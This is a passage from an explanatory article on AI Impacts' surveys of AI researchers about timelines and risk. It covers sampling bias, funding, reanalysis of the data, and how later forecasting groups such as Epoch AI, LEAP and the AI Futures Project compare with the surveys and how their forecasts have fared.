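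The 2016 data don't support Mitchell's guess about junior researchers. Grace and colleagues looked up 399 people who hadn't replied and found that they differed only slightly from respondents in seniority, citations, gender and country. In 2023, however, women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they tended to expect HLMI earlier and to see more risk, so a perfectly balanced sample might have shown slightly more concern.

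None of this can show what the 85% who didn't respond believe. Many researchers who find the subject silly may also ignore surveys about the future of AI, and comparing citation counts would not detect them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a heavily self-selected group, people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard University, who answered an adapted version of the extinction question beforehand. Their average was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the AI researchers of 2023, and their median answer was in the 40–60% band. The wording differed a little and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the gap is so wide that the AI Impacts sample can hardly consist mostly of people who responded because they were worried.

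### Did funders or allies shape the results?

Scientific American named Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds as backers of AI Impacts and reported that some researchers suspected the effective altruism movement of influencing how the survey framed existential risk. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruists' campaigning on AI, said people were having second thoughts about letting the movement "set the agenda". Grace told the magazine that she could "probably denounce EA or something", but that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct. She added that beliefs at AI Impacts were "more all over the place than people think".

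In the FAQ she argues that the survey's funders had little influence over it. Much of the money raised goes to respondents, to get more of them to answer and so reduce bias, and she says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. That is reasonable. Her other argument, that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find and so there is no need to please anyone, is weaker. Two months after she wrote that, the fund MIRI holds for AI Impacts was down to $2,399. Surveys may be easier to fund than AI Impacts' other work, but the project as a whole evidently couldn't count on funding.

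The survey answers are better evidence. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, before Open Philanthropy had given AI Impacts anything, and again in 2022 and 2023, when grants were far larger. The dates can also be compared with those from a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who had no part in the AI Impacts survey and put almost the same HLMI question to a broader range of experts. His median was 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 on the same measure for the 2016 round.

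Grace also roughly tested whether the logos on the survey invitation attracted sympathetic respondents. In 2022 she sent some invitations with different combinations of the Oxford, FHI, MIRI and AI Impacts logos, and some with no logo. Before reminders, response rates were 8–9% for all the combinations. She was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time and says it was not a careful experiment, but she thinks she would have noticed if MIRI's logo had made a marked difference.

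The stable 5% doesn't rule out bias in the original wording, because wording that pushed people towards higher numbers would have done so equally in every round. That wording came from people who already took the risk seriously. Müller and Bostrom were asking experts about the dangers of superintelligence at FHI before AI Impacts existed, and three of the 2016 round's five authors had FHI affiliations. FHI's influence is therefore easy to see in the choice of questions, but there is no good evidence that FHI or any funder changed the answers.

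### The same answers, counted differently

In December 2024 AI Impacts published *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data. It examines how analysts turn respondents' answers into the dates that newspapers print. A respondent's three points don't determine a curve, so analysts have to choose its shape. They can use a gamma distribution, but another shape could pass close to the same points and then rise faster or slower in later decades. Analysts also choose whether to average everyone's curves and whether to report only the year when the average reaches 50%.

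Adamczewski advised against relying on that median year. He preferred to combine the questions about tasks and occupations and give a range, with a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual headline, drawn from the same respondents, is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. His probability for almost the same date is lower largely because the people asked about occupations gave such late dates, and nobody knows why they did. Quoting 2047 by itself in effect ignores their answers.

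Weinstein-Raun recommended the report in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the announcement on the AI Impacts blog, and noted that Adamczewski had also released his code. Critics who distrust AI Impacts can now redo the calculation, but they still have to rely on the same respondents and the questions Grace's team asked.

### After FHI closed

FHI closed in April 2024. That month, AI Impacts announced an essay competition on its blog, with $25,000 in prizes, on "the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy". Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former FHI researcher, announced the winners on the blog in October. AI Impacts was thus still publishing people from FHI six years after the first survey paper appeared in a journal, though on a subject far from forecasting.

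FHI's closure changed little for the survey. FHI, which had also once funded AI Impacts, was no longer an institutional partner by the time the 2023 results came out, and Brauner worked in a department that stayed open. Grace could no longer put FHI's name on her invitations, but judging by her 2022 trial, this made little difference. In that trial, invitations that named only Oxford drew an especially high response, and those that named both Oxford and FHI drew an especially low one. Grace attributed the difference to noise.

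## Epoch AI, Metaculus and other later forecasting groups

When Grace and Christiano started AI Impacts, hardly anyone studied AI forecasting full-time. Several organizations now do, and AI Impacts, with one researcher, is among the smallest. No formal partnership between AI Impacts and any of the others is on record, but a few people have worked with both AI Impacts and the newer groups, some donors have funded both, and the newer groups have reused the survey's wording and results.

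### Epoch AI

Epoch AI collects data on what goes into AI, such as chips, money and computing power, and tests what models can do. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. They founded an organization after their 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, succeeded. In *Announcing Epoch*, the seven founders wrote that they were working closely with Open Philanthropy and with Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement. Epoch wrote on the EA Forum that Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. AI Impacts has the same kind of arrangement with MIRI, but Epoch now describes itself as an independent nonprofit.

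AI Impacts had studied hardware prices, computing power and past technological trends before Epoch existed. Its discontinuity study took 37 trends from very different technologies, while Epoch's volunteers covered hundreds of AI systems. Epoch now also maintains databases of AI chips, computing clusters and data centres. AI Impacts' collection is more useful for studying whether technologies ever advance abruptly, because it includes cases like the atomic bomb, which have no equivalent in a dataset about AI alone. But it can't be used to measure how fast training compute is growing, which Epoch tracks. It is unclear how much Epoch's founders drew on AI Impacts' earlier pages.

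Epoch AI's staff page, *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, listed Tom Adamczewski as a senior research engineer in March 2026. He reanalysed AI Impacts' survey in 2024 and may have joined Epoch after finishing that work. The page also listed Daniel Kokotajlo, an early contributor to the AI Impacts blog, as a research advisor. Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, the two Open Philanthropy staff who investigated its 2020 grant to AI Impacts, were on the page too, apparently as board members.

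### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus is a forecasting website that opened in 2015. Question writers must specify in advance what would settle each question. Users then enter probabilities, which they can revise at any time, and the site scores them once the answer is known. For questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, will arrive, Metaculus combines the forecasts into a community median and a range of dates, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

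This makes a Metaculus forecast more current than a survey, but anyone can take part, so it isn't a poll of experts. In *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, a reader complained that an article had cited the site as evidence of what experts think. The reader also wanted the article to mention the 69-year gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

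Metaculus forecasts show a similar gap. On 31 October 2022, its users gave even odds of "weak" AGI by 2028 and of "strong" AGI, which has a stricter definition, by 2040. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports these dates alongside the 2061 date from AI Impacts' first survey.

Metaculus and AI Impacts don't appear to have run a joint project, although some Metaculus questions may well draw on AI Impacts' survey, ESPAI. Manifold, a rival site where people bet with play money, does have a question based on the survey, titled *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*. Users bet on whether the median answer on that outcome will exceed 5% in the next round of ESPAI. At one point they put the chance at 69%, even though the median had stayed at 5% for three rounds.

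### The same experts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has published forecasts about AI since its early tournaments in 2022. Its closest counterpart to ESPAI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public. The institute plans to run the panel for three years.

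AI Impacts surveys a new list of researchers each time, so when its forecast date for HLMI moved in 2023, Grace's team had to check whether the shift came from having different respondents rather than from people changing their minds. The institute uses a panel, so it can compare each person's answer with their earlier one. It did this with a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means "technology of the decade" (such as credit cards) and 8 means "technology of the century" (such as electricity).

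The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave to this question in summer 2025 and again in April or May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, the paper can also show how individuals changed their answers, and 15% of participants went up by more than a full point while 11% went down by more than one.

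The panel has only 264 people, far fewer than the 2,778 in AI Impacts' 2023 round, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. People who forecast AI every month may also come to differ from colleagues who don't.

Some LEAP questions ask what the panel itself will conclude. This lets the Forecasting Research Institute settle a vague question, but it is easy to mistake a forecast of other people's opinions for a forecast of the event. *Introducing LEAP* contained a mistake of this kind, which the institute corrected after readers objected.

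AI Impacts and the institute have no known joint research, but they do argue with each other's work. In her FAQ, Grace answered a study from the institute by Karger and colleagues.

### From AI Impacts to *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo is the most prominent link between AI Impacts and the later groups. In September 2019 AI Impacts republished a post of his from the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. He then worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and after leaving he called for more transparency from AI companies. He is now executive director of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded in 2024. His AI Futures Project biography doesn't mention AI Impacts.

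The AI Futures Project says it gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. The fund also supports AI Impacts. Thomas Larsen, the project's research lead, used to do safety research at MIRI.

Kokotajlo's method has changed considerably. In the 2019 post he argued by analogy to historical cases, much as Grace did in the discontinuity study, and warned that the result was at best "just one argument among many". For the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, he and his co-authors wrote a detailed story of the next few years, with dates and figures that could turn out to be wrong. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in episode 50 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026) that they chose the dates because the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed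 one could be. Adding detail makes a story easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, made that check in February 2026. For each figure, they compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at around $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was well behind, at 74.5% against a predicted 85% by mid-2025.

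In July 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the figure to about 75%. It had more data by then, but it had also dropped some older predictions from its mid-2026 grading, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those was the SWE-bench prediction, which had been wrong, so some of the improvement may come from dropping those predictions.

The choice of reference curve matters here, as it did for the steamship *Great Eastern*. Lifland and Kokotajlo looked at the length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times the pace expected from a central run of their 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace expected from the graph they had published, which contained an error.

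### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran forecasting surveys for 2025 and 2026. It wrote up the 2025 results with Epoch and the AI Futures Project. Lifland decided how the 2025 questions should resolve, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard. Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413. The AI Futures Project also helped design the 2026 survey, according to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

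AI Digest defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in almost exactly the words of AI Impacts' survey, though there is no sign that AI Impacts took part. The 421 forecasters came mainly from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Epoch AI reported that most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have "extremely bad" results, while the median chance given by AI Impacts' respondents was 5%.

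| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

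These forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, and they still underestimated its revenue by almost half. They were much better at predicting benchmark scores, with cybersecurity the main exception. Some had expected AI companies to avoid publicizing high cybersecurity scores, in case doing so brought them more scrutiny.

### Why the dates can't be ranked

| Forecast | Date | What has to happen | Who answered, and when |
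|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2047 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 1,714 AI researchers, October 2023 |
| LEAP, from the Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Most panelists agree that commercial AI can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | Expert panel and superforecasters, April–May 2026 |
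| AI Digest survey, from Epoch AI | 2030 | HLMI, worded as by AI Impacts | Volunteers, around the start of 2025 |
| AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) | Mid-2028 | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 |

All four are medians, but the LEAP dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 50%). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). Interpolating between the two forecasts puts that at roughly 2057, about seven years later than the experts' conditional date. This is an approximation because it combines medians from different questions.

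Kokotajlo's date is for a narrower achievement than human-level AI, because an AI could replace every programmer at a company and still be unable to run a hospital ward. The AI Futures Project also assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. It settled on that assumption only in mid-2026.

A simple version of its calculation starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Call this speed-up U, so that U = 2 means they work twice as fast. If U − 1 doubles every d months, the time until a speed-up of 20, Kokotajlo's guess for an Automated Coder, is

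months = d × log₂[(20 − 1) / (U − 1)]

In mid-2026 Kokotajlo put U at 2 and d at 5, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028. The result depends heavily on U, which is not well known. A study by METR, an organization that tests AI models, found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4 on average. If nothing else changes, a starting U of 1.2 gives 33 months and a starting U of 4 gives 13.

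AI Impacts and AI Digest asked about the same thing, but their dates are 17 years apart. AI Digest's respondents answered over a year later, but who they were also matters. They followed a publication about AI progress, while AI Impacts surveyed published researchers. The shared definition may also be less firm than it looks, since the AI Futures Project, in its account of the survey, described HLMI as AI that beats humans at every *cognitive* task, which would exclude physical work such as plumbing.

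The LEAP experts gave a later date than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, although they answered two and a half years later and their question left out physical work. The dates alone don't show whether the LEAP experts were more cautious or the other conditions in their question made the milestone harder to reach. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the selection of experts and the framing of questions can distort such surveys.

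### How the forecasts have fared

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist, compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although events had moved more slowly than in its scenario. His own forecasts were often too low. For example, he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

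AI Impacts' survey contains one of the largest misses. In December 2024 its respondents' median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. A median date leaves a 50% chance of an earlier one, so a single early success doesn't prove the researchers wrong, but a 28-year gap fits the general pattern. LEAP's experts disagreed widely on a similar question in 2025. A quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

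LEAP's shorter-range forecasts have sometimes gone out of date almost at once. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had together solved three, so the improvement was smaller than it seemed.

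In spring 2026 the panelists forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The superforecasters, who had previously expected slower progress than the experts, now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

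These misses are a reason to distrust late dates, but they don't show that the earliest dates are right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they are good evidence of AI's ability to automate real jobs. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades, disagree on this point. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by late 2026.
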